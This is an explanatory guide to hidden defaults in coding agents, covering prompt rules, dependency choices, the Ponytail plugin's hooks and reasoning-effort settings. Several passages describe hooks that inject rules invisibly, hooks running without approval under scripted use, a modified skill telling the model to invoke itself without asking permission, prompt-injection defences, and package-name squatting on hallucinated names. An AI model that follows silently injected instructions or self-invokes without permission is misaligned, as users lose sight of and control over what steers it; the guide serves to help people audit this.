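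A harness can also have different defaults for different models. OpenCode selects one of nine base prompts according to the model's name, and the one for Claude lacks the four-line rule. Codex's prompt for GPT-5.2 included a rule against fixing unrelated bugs, but its prompt for GPT-5.6 has no such rule. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that the newer models learned this norm in training. This is a guess, because the researchers read source code and did not run the agents.

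### Checking for conflicting instructions

Instructions can also conflict, so the model has to choose which to follow. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such conflicts in a system prompt. The tool divides the prompt into blocks and labels each one by topic and type (order, prohibition, advice or information). It then compares the blocks using five rules, which check for an order that contradicts a prohibition, the same topic covered twice, text repeated verbatim, unclear priorities, and an instruction that implicitly depends on another.

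Claude Code 2.1.50 yielded 56 blocks. Checking every pair against every rule would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 evaluations, so Arbiter first discards pairs that share no topic or are of the wrong types, which leaves 100 to 200. Simple code checks two of the five rules, and a language model checks the other three.

The analysis found 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions: one part of the prompt required the model to always use its to-do list, while the instructions for commits and pull requests forbade it. Thirteen were overlaps, in which two or three passages stated the same rule with small differences. One of these rules banned unnecessary new files, so this check can help find a preference for simplicity that appears in several places.

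Arbiter also has an open-ended stage in which a series of language models read the prompt and are told to note anything interesting. Each model receives the earlier models' findings and looks for something new. This stage found conflicting instructions about brevity in Gemini CLI's prompt, which requires an explanation before every tool call but also limits output to fewer than three lines. An agent can't follow both instructions in a task with several tool calls. Across three agents, the stage produced 152 findings and cost 27 cents.

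In a corrected version of October 2026, Mason withdrew two of the safeguards claimed for those findings. He had not recorded a human verdict on each finding, so nobody knows how many are genuine. The models could not confirm each other's findings either, because they had been told not to repeat any. Only one person labelled the 21 problems in Claude Code. All of these findings concern the text of the prompts, and a contradiction there may never affect what the agent does.

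A more basic limitation is that Arbiter looks for conflicts between rules, so it would not reveal a default objective in a prompt whose rules all favour less code. Users can check for this themselves by labelling each rule as favouring less code, more code or neither, then comparing the first two groups.

The maker's prompt can also conflict with the user's own files, a case Arbiter did not examine. Anthropic found such conflicts in its staff's sessions, where a single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so.

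Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* recommends having the model read a user's instruction files and quote both sides of every contradiction. Its author's own check found a rule whose explanation used the pattern it banned. Mason doubts that a model can reliably notice conflicts in instructions it is following. Giving the instructions to a separate session as a document to examine avoids at least part of that problem.

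### The reduction of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its most advanced models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Thariq Shihipar writes in the announcement that the company had been constraining the model too tightly. He says it once needed strict rules to prevent the worst outcomes, but the new models could use their judgement instead.

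His example is the rule to write no comments by default. Anthropic knew the rule was wrong for some requests, such as when very complex code needed a longer explanation, but kept it to reduce mistakes overall, because older models often wrote incorrect comments. Most users had no way of knowing about this tradeoff.

The announcement implies that the newest models don't need most of the old lines to do well on Anthropic's evaluations. The lines may still have affected those models' code, and the models they were written for may have needed them. The article doesn't name the evaluations or say how small a loss they could detect. If the evaluations mainly check whether code passes tests, the agent could have started writing longer programs or more error handling without changing its score. Anthropic also reports only one result for the whole reduction, so the effect of any single rule is unknown.

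Some of the text was moved rather than deleted. Guidance on code review and verification went into skills, and guidance on tools went into the tool descriptions.

The cut also left some models' prompts unchanged. Product Compass found in captured requests that the prompt for Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off. Fable 5 also received a short prompt. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words, including the rules against abstractions, error handling and comments. On this evidence, a developer who switches from Fable 5 to Sonnet 5 to save money would also bring back the simplicity rules.

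For the newest models, the comment rule has been replaced by a one-sentence instruction to write code that "reads like the surrounding code" in its comments, naming and idiom. This is also a default objective, namely consistency with the existing code. It suits a well-kept project, but in a project with cryptic names and no comments, it favours more cryptic names and uncommented code. A user who wants the new code to be better than the old has to ask for that.

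Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 warns that the model readily narrates its work and often writes longer messages than its predecessors. The guide recommends a short instruction to be concise. This instruction should specify that it applies to messages and not to code.

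## How to check defaults about dependencies

To meet a requirement, a coding agent can often write the code itself, call the standard library (the code that comes with the programming language), use a package the project already has, or install a new one. Users seldom say which they want, so the choice can depend on a default objective. Some instructions, such as those in the Ponytail plugin, rank these options openly, but a preference may also show only in the agent's changes.

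The choice between a package and the standard library matters more when the standard library lacks what the task needs. A login system has to hash passwords, which means scrambling them so that someone who steals the database can't read them. Python's standard library has a suitable function, PBKDF2, and the package bcrypt does the same job, so avoiding the package makes little difference. The system may also give each logged-in user a JWT, a signed token that the server checks on every later request. The standard library can compute signatures but has no functions for JWTs, so an agent that avoids packages must write its own code to build the tokens, check their signatures and reject expired ones.

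A preference for few packages can conflict with a preference for short code. For example, a token library replaces many lines with one call, so an agent would choose it to minimize lines but write its own code to minimize packages.

### What the prompts contain about packages

Gemini CLI's June 2025 prompt treated existing projects and new ones differently. Willison's copy, posted as simonw in *System prompt for Gemini CLI*, includes the rule "NEVER assume a library/framework is available or appropriate." The model must first check that the project already uses the package. This prevents failures from missing packages. The rule doesn't forbid new packages, but the word "appropriate" favours those already in the project.

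An empty folder has no established packages for the agent to follow. Willison noted that the same prompt listed technologies to prefer when the user hadn't specified any. *feat(core): overhaul system prompt for rigor, integrity, and intent alignment* (NTaylorMullen, 2026) describes a rewrite of the prompt that Google merged on 7 February 2026 for the Gemini 3 family only. For new applications, the rewritten prompt favours "Vanilla CSS" (plain stylesheets with no styling package) and "modern, platform-appropriate tech stacks", such as React with TypeScript or FastAPI. It therefore steers the agent away from styling packages and towards particular packages for the rest of the application.

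Codex's prompts vary by model, so a search of its public repository for "library", "package", "dependency" and "framework" should start with the prompt file for the model being used.

Gemini CLI's source code is becoming less useful as a guide to what Google's users receive. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (May 2026) announced a successor and said Gemini CLI would remain available through paid API keys. FOSS Force (2026) dates the change to 18 June and describes the successor as proprietary. People who have moved to it will need to capture their own requests.

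### What agents choose when nobody names a tool

Amplifying, a company that sells benchmarks to makers of developer tools, has measured what agents choose. For its first study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) wrote 100 requests that named no product, such as "add user authentication". They gave the requests to Claude Code in four small starter projects and reset the project after each request. Each run had 270 requests because not every request suited every project. Three runs with each of three models produced 2,430 responses.

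Claude Code subagents then read each response and extracted the main tool. They identified one in 2,073 responses, and in 252 of those (12%) the agent had written its own solution. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these 252 by hand and judged about 80% of them genuine, so the true share is probably a little lower. In 38% of the 357 responses with no clear choice, the agent had asked a question first, for example about the expected number of background jobs.

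Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026) repeats the requests with two newer models. The table shows custom code as a share of the choices Amplifying could identify.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Monitoring and error tracking | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
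| Authentication | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

The overall share nearly doubled, but not every category rose steadily. The share for caching (storing results for reuse) rose with every model, while authentication's fell before it rose and that for feature flags peaked with Opus 4.6. The figures for single categories also come from few cases. For example, Fable 5's 57% for caching is 16 choices out of 28.

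A default can change when a user updates the model. In the Python project, Ong and Vikati found that Sonnet 4.5 chose Redis, a separate data store that several processes can share, for caching in 93% of cases. Opus 4.6 chose it in 29% and wrote its own cache in 50%.

A custom in-memory cache can be the better choice for a small service. Fable 5 justified one by noting that the project ran as a single process, and suggested switching to Redis once it ran as several. The in-memory rate limiter in the first section depended on the same assumption, but here the agent told the user about it. Fable named Redis as the later replacement for all 16 of its custom caches. But across all categories, it named a replacement for only 53 of its 163 custom solutions, so a solution may have a similar limit even if the agent doesn't mention one.

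Sometimes an agent writes its own code because it can't set up the dependency itself. In a browser application, Fable 5 built its own login because the hosted service Supabase needed an account and keys that only the user could create. The user could have created the account in a few minutes. The login Fable 5 built ran entirely in the browser, so it could hide a page but couldn't protect data on a server, since users control what their own browsers run.

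Restricted network access can also lead an agent to avoid packages. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) reproduces a Codex session in which the sandbox blocked the npm registry, the main source of JavaScript packages. Codex wrote its own access control, reported that `npm install` had failed and offered to swap in an authentication package later. The session doesn't show whether the block affected Codex's choice. A user who sees an agent avoid packages should check its network settings as well as its instructions.

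Ong's study compared Codex running GPT-5.3 with Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Each agent gave 735 responses across 12 categories and five projects. Codex wrote a custom solution in 28% of cases and Claude Code in 33%. For rate limiting, the shares were 32% and 33%. These numbers can't be compared with the table above because the categories differ. Ong also counted a response as a custom solution if the agent wrote code, regardless of which tools it mentioned, so the shares partly reflect how often each agent built something instead of giving advice.

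The project often mattered more than the agent. For access control, Claude wrote its own solution in 81% of cases and Codex in 55%. But in the project that used Ruby on Rails, a web framework, both usually chose the established package Pundit. All the projects in these studies were small and had few packages installed, so agents may write less of their own code in a mature codebase, where they have more existing packages to use.

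### Why the choices don't reveal their cause

Ong and Vikati attribute Claude Code's choices to its training data, later tuning and system prompt, but their study can't separate the effects of the three. Amplifying attributes the rise in custom code to the newer generation of models, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came within a point of each other. But Amplifying tested the three older models in February and the newer ones starting in June. Claude Code's instructions changed in between, and by April they no longer included the line about trying the simplest approach first. The two newer models could resemble each other partly because they ran under similar instructions.

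Another comparison suggests that these defaults come from training. *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) compares how Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models answered the same 60 questions in English and in Chinese. About 96% of their main choices in English were Western tools, and their answers changed in Chinese. A written rule about packages would not normally depend on the user's language, but the text a model learned from differs between languages. This evidence is indirect because each model ran in a different agent with its own prompt.

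### Libraries and hand-written code in a security test

Amplifying's choice studies recorded what agents picked but not whether it worked well. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, attacked the finished programs. They asked each agent to build an application with a login, file uploads, search, administrator controls, webhooks (messages from other services) and a production configuration. The requests described the features but did not mention security. Each agent built the application three times in FastAPI, a Python web framework, and three times in Next.js 14, a JavaScript framework, for a total of 12 sessions. They then ran 33 exploit tests.

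Claude, running Opus 4.6, installed bcrypt for passwords and used a library for tokens in all six of its sessions. Codex, running GPT-5.4, hashed passwords with the language's built-in functions every time and wrote its own token code in at least two sessions. Their overall scores on the main tests were almost equal, at 84.7% for Claude and 83.3% for Codex. Claude did better on the login tests (94.4% against 80.6%) and Codex on file uploads (83.3% against 66.7%). The login tests also covered other behavior, such as duplicate registrations, so Codex's lower login score doesn't show that hand-written token code was at fault.

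Codex's three FastAPI sessions had the same test results, but one used a token library, another used hand-written token code, and the third's method was unclear. A team that looked only at the tests would not have known that it had its own security code to maintain.

Scores differed far more between the two frameworks than between the two agents. They were 92–96% in FastAPI and 73–75% in Next.js, which supplies fewer ready-made protections. In two of Claude's three Next.js sessions, the upload feature accepted `.exe` files, which are Windows programs, because the code never checked the file type. Codex had trouble with cross-origin settings, which control whether a browser lets a page from one site call a service on another. Before some calls, the browser sends a "preflight" request for permission. FastAPI includes a component that answers it, but in Next.js the agent has to write the response.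 Codex's version failed in two of three sessions, or in all three according to a later passage in the study.

These counts are too small to estimate how often the faults occur, since two in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The faults also don't show that either agent should have installed more packages. Checking a file type takes a few lines of code and no package, and the study lists no ready-made alternative for cross-origin settings in Next.js. The agents didn't add a rate limit in any of the 12 sessions, by hand or with a library. They mostly left out protections that nobody had requested, so asking for them would probably help more than a general rule for or against dependencies.

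### The case for fewer packages

Each package makes the project depend on code that other people can change. On 31 March 2026, according to the same study, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a package with roughly 83 million downloads a week. The attacker published two versions that installed a trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. The security company Socket flagged them within six minutes, but a project that installed the newest version before the warning arrived could have been infected.

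Earlier that month, a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM within five days. LiteLLM is the gateway that Hodgson used to capture Claude Code's requests, so even a tool for inspecting an agent adds to this risk.

The trojan reached axios users through a second package, plain-crypto-js, which the malicious axios versions listed as a dependency. Packages bring in other packages, so counting only those the agent names understates the exposure. Suppose each package has an independent 0.1% chance of delivering a malicious release to the project in a year. With n packages, the chance of at least one malicious release is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 18.1% for 200 packages. Adding a package with no dependencies raises it to 18.2%, while adding one that brings in 49 others raises it to 22.1%. The 0.1% is invented and real risks are neither equal nor independent, but the example shows how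 the risk from adding one package depends on how many others it brings in.

How a project installs packages also affects the risk. Neither agent in the security study pinned its packages to exact versions or added checks on the downloaded files. A lockfile records exact versions and usually a checksum for each file, so a fresh install won't silently pick up a newer, malicious release. Teams that need many packages can use one to reduce their exposure without asking the agent to rewrite the packages, though it can't help if the recorded version was already malicious.

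Models also sometimes name packages that don't exist. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish a package under one of them. The installation then succeeds and may run the attacker's code, so a successful install doesn't prove that the package is genuine.

Packages also need upkeep, since new releases can change how they behave, maintainers can abandon them, and someone has to apply security fixes. Hand-written code avoids this work, but the team has to find its flaws itself. If researchers find a flaw in PyJWT, a public warning reaches everyone who scans their dependencies, but nobody outside the team will look for the same flaw in its private version. Scanners may miss such flaws too. Ong and Vikati ran four on the 12 sessions, and none found a problem, although the exploit tests did. For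 a small formatting function, the hand-written version will often be the safer choice. Hand-written token code is harder to justify, because its mistakes can let attackers in while every ordinary login still works.

### A check for each change

The following check makes the agent's choice visible before anyone accepts the code.

1. **List the new packages.** Compare the file that declares dependencies, such as `package.json` or `pyproject.toml`, with its previous version. Then compare the lockfile to see how many further packages came along. For each package that the agent named, confirm on the registry that the spelling is right and that the package has a history and a known maintainer.
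2. **List the new hand-written replacements.** No file records these. Give the change to a separate session and ask which new functions do a job that the standard library, an installed package or a well-known package already does. Searching the code and the agent's summary for "later", "swap" and "production" can turn up notes like Fable's about Redis.
3. **Ask for the rejected alternative** where the code handles authentication, encryption, dates or parsing. A useful wording is: "Which existing library would do this, and which cases does it handle that our code does not?" The answer is a new comparison, not a reliable record of why the agent chose as it did, so it needs testing.
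4. **Test one of the cases that the agent names.** For a token, this could be an expired one or one with an altered signature. For dates, it could be the night when the clocks change.

The fourth step matters in parsing, for example. Suppose an agent reads a spreadsheet export by splitting each line at the commas. The line `Ann Smith,42` correctly gives two fields, but `"Smith, Ann",42` gives three, which puts the age in the wrong column. The `csv` module in Python's standard library reads both lines correctly, so the better alternative here would add no dependency.

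## How plugins install an objective for every session

Users can install a default objective themselves. A plugin can add a page of rules to the model's context at the start of every session, and those rules apply to every request, including kinds of work the user didn't have in mind when they installed the plugin.

Ponytail, an open-source plugin that tells agents to write as little code as possible, is the best-known example. According to InfoQ's *Ponytail Agent Skill Corrects Its Own Benchmark After Contributor Challenge*, it came out on 12 June 2026 and had over 82,000 GitHub stars by August. It addresses the common complaint that agents write more code than a task needs. For example, an agent asked for a date picker may install a library, write a wrapper component and add a stylesheet, even though `<input type="date">` displays the browser's built-in one.

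### Ponytail's order of preference

The June version of the rules, *Ponytail, lazy senior dev mode*, gives the model six options to consider before it writes any code. The model must stop at the first one that holds:

1. Leave the feature out if it doesn't need to exist. Programmers call this YAGNI ("You aren't gonna need it"), the rule of building nothing before it is needed.
2. Use the standard library.
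3. Use a native platform feature, such as the browser's date picker.
4. Use a dependency that the project has already installed.
5. Write one line.
6. Write the minimum code that works.

A new package is not among the six options, and a separate rule tells the model to avoid adding one if it can.

This order is stricter than the score in the first section, where a much better fit could outweigh extra lines. Here, the agent must take the first option that works, even if a later one would be much better. The choice therefore depends on what counts as working. Suppose a hotel wants a date picker for its booking page. The browser's date picker can enforce an earliest and a latest date, but it can't grey out individual nights that are already taken. If the request only mentions a date picker, the agent can stop at the third option and never consider the booked nights.

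Later versions changed the order. *Ponytail*, the skill file for version 5, puts reusing the project's existing code second, ahead of using the standard library. Under the June order, an agent could have hashed passwords with Python's built-in PBKDF2 in a project that already used bcrypt, and the new step should prevent that. The file also instructs the model to read the affected code first and list every place the change must reach. The model is then to choose the first option that "fully works" and, when two options are the same size, to prefer the one that handles edge cases correctly. The file leaves the model to decide whether "fully works" already includes edge cases. If it doesn't, size takes priority over handling them correctly.

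The exceptions bar the agent from cutting validation at trust boundaries (where data arrives from outside the program), error handling that prevents data loss, security, accessibility, calibration that real hardware needs, or anything the user asked for. In the rate-limiting example, the developer asked for 100 requests a minute, so an agent that notices the four processes should write the 40-line shared counter. But an agent that doesn't notice them would consider the 15-line counter complete without breaking any of these rules.

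Version 5 also tells the agent to add a code comment when it takes a shortcut with a known limit, and to end each reply with what it skipped or did not check. The comments may be rare in practice. JetBrains tested version 4.8.4, which had a similar rule, and its *Ponytail Skill for Claude Code* reports that the comment appeared once in 80 trials. Some of those tasks may not have called for a shortcut, but a missing comment doesn't show that the agent took no shortcuts.

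Ponytail has three levels. At "lite", the agent builds what the user asked for and mentions a smaller option in one line. The default, "full", applies the rules as written, and "ultra" also has the agent question the request before it builds anything. The user can turn the rules off with `/ponytail off`, or by saying "stop ponytail" or "normal mode". *@dietrichgebert/ponytail* (dietrichgebert, 2026) describes the plugin as active in every session, so the rules will presumably be back in the next one. A configuration file or the environment variable `PONYTAIL_DEFAULT_MODE` sets the starting level.

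### Why an ordinary skill may never load

The simplest way to install Ponytail's rules is to copy the skill file into the agent's skills folder. The model then decides whether to load the skill, and the skill's description included an instruction to load it for any coding task.

JetBrains tried this in ten Claude Code sessions, all with one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and it didn't load the skill in any of them. Ten sessions are too few to rule out a true loading rate of up to about 31%, but a user who installs the rules this way can't count on them having any effect.

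Stronger wording in the body of the skill file doesn't solve the problem, because the model reads the body only after it has loaded the skill. Older versions of the file state there that the rules are active in every response. An altered copy in one developer's public collection, also called *Ponytail*, includes a line there telling the model to invoke the skill unasked and never to request permission.

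### How a hook delivers the rules

Ponytail's plugin uses a hook, so the model has no say in whether the text arrives. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how this works in Claude Code:

1. The plugin includes a file, `hooks/hooks.json`, that pairs an event with a command. While the plugin is enabled, Claude Code adds these entries to the user's own hooks.
2. When a session starts, the `SessionStart` event triggers the command. The command runs with the user's full permissions on the machine.
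3. Claude Code takes the text that the command prints and inserts it before the user's first prompt. The model's first response waits until the hook has finished.
4. From then on, every request includes the text.

The text doesn't appear as a chat message, so the session looks ordinary to the user. The same event occurs when the user resumes a session or clears the conversation, and after compaction, when Claude Code replaces a long conversation with a summary. The hook can then supply the rules again, so they aren't lost during a long session the way a user's remark might be.

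A hook can deliver text to the model but can't make the model follow it. Anthropic recommends putting instructions that never change in CLAUDE.md and writing hook text as factual statements. Text that looks like commands from an outside system can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Claude then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context. If a hook's text exceeds 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives the model only the file's location and a preview of up to 2,000 characters, so a long set of rules might reach the model only in part.

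Hooks on later events can repeat an objective or add to it. A `UserPromptSubmit` hook can add text to every prompt, including those that Claude Code generates itself when a scheduled task runs or a background subagent reports back. A `PostToolUse` hook can put text next to a tool's result, so a plugin could insert the question "Could this code be shorter?" after every edit. The hook can also replace the result that the model sees. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* describes ordinary uses of hooks, such as supplying the project's current to-do list at the start of a session and adding the team's priorities to every request. A plugin can add an objective such as "use the least code" in the same way.

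A skill can include its own hooks. Once the user or the model invokes the skill, these hooks normally keep running for the rest of the session, so a skill used for one early task can affect later tasks.

Subagents start with their own instructions, but plugins can add to them through hooks. A `SubagentStart` hook can insert text at the start of a subagent's conversation, and hooks on tool calls run in subagents as they do in the main session. JetBrains notes that the Ponytail plugin injects its rules again into subagents. If a user asks a subagent to find the best library for producing PDF invoices, a subagent with Ponytail's rules in its context may answer that the project doesn't need a library. The user would read that as a research finding, even if it came mostly from the rules.

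### What the user sees and approves

In a Claude Code session, `/plugin install` opens a pane with the plugin's description before installing anything. The pane can also list the skills, hooks and other components the plugin will add. For plugins in Anthropic's official marketplace, it can estimate how many tokens the plugin adds to each message. Anthropic introduced the component list in release 2.1.145, so people who installed plugins with earlier releases didn't see it.

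Even the current pane may show little about Ponytail. Its users first add the developer's own marketplace, and Anthropic warns that the pane can show only a notice for plugins from such marketplaces, saying that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. A full list of components would show only that the plugin contains a hook. The user has to open the plugin's files to see what instructions the hook gives the model.

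Installing from the shell with `claude plugin install` skips the pane. A plugin can also declare dependencies on other plugins, which Claude Code installs, enables and lists in its success message.

Codex has a separate approval step for hooks. dietrichgebert tells Codex users to install the plugin, open `/hooks`, trust its two hooks and start a new thread. Someone who skips the approval may have the plugin installed without its rules in force. The package page for Pi, another coding agent, warns that packages can execute code and influence the agent's behaviour, and advises users to review the source first.

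In an interactive session, Claude Code doesn't run hooks from its settings files until the user accepts a dialog saying that they trust the folder. When a script starts Claude Code with the `-p` option, no dialog appears and Claude Code treats the folder as trusted, so hooks that someone else committed to the repository run without the user's approval.

### Where a plugin is active, and who knows about it

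Anthropic lets people enable a plugin at several scopes, which determine who gets it:

| Scope | Who gets the plugin | Where the choice is stored |
|---|---|---|
| User | One person, in every project on the machine | `~/.claude/settings.json` |
| Project | Everyone who works in the repository and has installed the plugin | `.claude/settings.json`, shared with the code |
| Local | One person, in one repository | `.claude/settings.local.json` |
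| Managed | People whose organisation installs it for them | The organisation's managed settings |
| Synced | People who enable it in their claude.ai account, or whose organisation does | The claude.ai account |

A local setting overrides a project setting, which overrides a user setting. Users can't turn off a managed plugin, but they can turn off a synced one unless the organisation requires it.

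People who install Ponytail generally know its aim, because the name and description make it clear. The objective becomes hidden when someone else inherits the setup. At project scope, each colleague still has to run an install command once for each copy of the repository, but a setup script can do that for them, and they may never see what it installed. For agents without plugin support, dietrichgebert suggests copying the rules into the project as an AGENTS.md file, so colleagues receive them with the code without installing anything. A public skill directory also lists *Ponytail* in the tanstack/ai repository, where contributors may receive the skill in the same way, though as an ordinary skill it may never load.

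Forgetting that a plugin is installed has much the same effect. Someone might install the plugin at user scope while building a prototype in June and start work on a payment system in November. The plugin would still be active, because user scope covers every project on the machine. Since version 5.3, Ponytail has made forgetting less likely in Claude Code by showing a band above the prompt with the cost of the task and buttons for changing the level. The band doesn't appear in the VS Code chat panel, in cloud sessions or in runs with `-p`, and the user can hide it.

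A plugin can also be enabled without its hooks running. Administrators can restrict Claude Code to hooks that the organisation manages, which blocks those of ordinary plugins. Ponytail's rules would then be available only as a skill, and judging by the ten sessions, the model might never load it.

### The baseline that was running the plugin

Ponytail's developers ran into this problem in their own benchmark, which they had rebuilt after outside criticism to compare Claude Code with and without the plugin on a real project. JetBrains reports that the developers then found the plugin's `SessionStart` hook firing in every arm of the comparison, including the baseline that was supposed to run without Ponytail. They documented the fault themselves.

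If a plugin's hook also fires in the baseline runs, it hides some or all of the plugin's effect. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines for a task on its own and 50 with the plugin. If the hook fires in every baseline run, both sets of runs average 50 lines and the plugin appears to do nothing. If it fires in 40% of the baseline runs, the baseline averages 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 lines, so the measured saving is 30 lines out of 80, or 37.5%, when the true saving is 50%. The results would still look normal, because every run finishes normally and the numbers are plausible.

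JetBrains took precautions against this in its own test, which found a modest reduction in code. It ran the tasks in isolated containers and generated the rules with the plugin's own script so the wording was exact. It then checked every trial and found the rules in all the Ponytail runs and none of the baseline runs. Unlike the plugin, however, JetBrains placed the rules after the task and didn't inject them into subagents.

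Developers can make the same mistake without running a formal benchmark. Someone who tries two models in Claude Code on their usual machine may be comparing how well each one follows the Ponytail plugin. Someone who compares Claude Code with Codex, and has the plugin in only one of them, may attribute the plugin's effect to the agent. A cloud session can also differ from a terminal session on the same project, because the cloud session doesn't read the settings file in the user's home folder.

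The safest baseline is a fresh container or user account with no plugins. Turning off hooks for a single run with `--settings '{"disableAllHooks": true}'` is quicker, but it doesn't stop hooks that the organisation manages, and it leaves skills and context files in place. With either method, developers should check the requests in both arms of the comparison.

### An inventory of plugins, hooks and skills

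The commands below are for Claude Code. Project and local settings differ between repositories, so the inventory needs repeating in each one that matters.

1. **List the plugins.** `claude plugin list` prints each plugin's version, scope and status. The Installed tab in `/plugin` also shows managed and synced plugins, with disabled ones under a collapsed heading. For each active plugin, `claude plugin details` followed by its name shows how many tokens it adds to every session. Anthropic's description of the breakdown mentions skills and agents but not text from hooks, so a low figure doesn't rule out a long set of injected rules.
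2. **List the hooks.** Typing `/hooks` in a session shows every configured hook and where it comes from, such as user settings, project settings or a plugin. `SessionStart`, `UserPromptSubmit` and `SubagentStart` deserve attention first. Selecting a hook shows the command it runs. If the command runs a script, the user has to open the script to see what text it adds.
3. **Search the skills and context files by content.** Names are unreliable, because people copy and rename skills. For example, *YAGNI*, a skill in another developer's collection, opens with the same words as Ponytail. A search for "lazy senior developer" finds both, and "least code", "one line" and "dependency" may turn up rules with a similar aim. The search should cover the personal and project skills folders as well as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md.
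4. **Check what arrived.** Claude Code saves the text that hooks inject in the session transcript, so a search there is a quick first check. A capture of the session's requests is still better evidence. The user should search it, including any subagent's requests, for a distinctive phrase from each set of rules found in the earlier steps. If a phrase is missing, the hook may not have run, or its text may have exceeded the 10,000-character limit. The debug log, which `claude --debug` turns on, records which hooks ran and how they ended.

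## How to find defaults that trade quality for speed and cost

Some defaults limit how much work the model does before it writes any code. A setting can limit how long the model reasons, an instruction can limit how many words it writes between steps, and the harness can remove the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Searching the instruction stack for words such as "simplest" or "dependency" will miss these defaults because they don't mention software design, but they can still change the solution. In the rate-limiting example, an agent that reasons less may never check how many processes the service runs. It would then write the in-memory counter even without a preference for short code.

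The best-documented cases come from Claude Code in spring 2026, when users had been complaining for weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes. Willison (2026) noted that the problems were in the harness, not the models.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
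| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits, lower token use |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | None; Anthropic had meant to delete it once, to make resumed sessions faster and cheaper |
| Limits on the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Fewer output tokens |

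The first two overlapped for almost two weeks. The third arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7 and, according to Anthropic's changelog, a new effort level called xhigh. Any difference a user noticed that week could have had several causes.

### A lower default for reasoning effort

Claude Code sends an effort level with its requests, and Anthropic chooses the level for users who haven't set one. The default was high when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. The model occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and it consumed many tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and charge for text. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" with much shorter waits on most tasks. It also let users do more before reaching their usage limits.

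That trade is sensible for routine work such as renaming a button, where long deliberation adds little. But users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had seen the loss in the tests and judged it small enough to accept, but later called this "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic did announce the change. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, dates it to 3 March. He says Anthropic told users about it in a dialog that let them opt out, and that Claude Code displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post, claims that Anthropic did not tell users, which both of the company's accounts contradict. Still, the announcement didn't reach everyone. One developer replied to Cherny that he learned of the new default only after output quality collapsed, and that he lost perhaps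 a day of work.

Anthropic then added startup notices and an effort selector, and brought back the keyword "ultrathink", which raises the effort for one turn. Most users kept the effort at medium. Some were probably satisfied with it, but others may have seen the setting without connecting it to their results, so the default was still hidden from them.

After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, and it later made xhigh the default for Opus 4.7. The people who complained may not be typical of those who kept medium, so the reversal doesn't show that high effort suits most users.

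A user can check the current effort level by typing `/effort` or by finding the effort value in a captured request. The captured request is more reliable. For example, in the release that introduced `xhigh`, selecting `xhigh` for a model that didn't support it resulted in `high` instead.

### What more effort bought in one experiment

The size of the effect is hard to judge from complaints. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had coding agents build the same application 90 times from one detailed specification: an online board where a team posts and moves cards during a review meeting. An evaluator checked 14 requirements and gave each 3 points if it worked immediately, 2 if the agent fixed it after one corrective prompt, and 1 if it stayed broken, for a maximum of 42 points per run.

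The comparison of effort levels used Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, with six runs for each combination in the table. Playwright lets the agent operate and inspect the application in a browser.

| Addition | Perfect at first try, high effort | Perfect at first try, xhigh effort | Median cost, high | Median cost, xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $3.06 | $3.33 |
| Playwright | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $4.34 | $5.59 |
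| Full design prompt | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | $4.28 | $5.17 |
| Short design prompt | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | $4.14 | $4.73 |

In the first three rows, higher effort raised the number of perfect runs from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18 and cut corrective prompts from 16 to 3. Playwright added 42% to the median cost at high effort and 68% at xhigh without making the application work better. Over half of the first-try failures in the study occurred when the evaluator installed the application or ran it in a Docker container, and a tool for inspecting web pages can't catch those failures.

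Mehta ran the short design prompt several weeks later and left it out of the headline result. With it included, the figures are 6 of 24 and 17 of 24. The gain is still large, but higher effort did not improve results for one of the four additions.

The average score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 because a fault that the agent repairs after one prompt still earns two of the three points. The average therefore barely reflects the developer's work of finding each fault and describing it to the agent. Scoring like this could explain why a maker records a slight loss when its users notice a large one, but that is conjecture, since Anthropic hasn't said how it scored its own tests.

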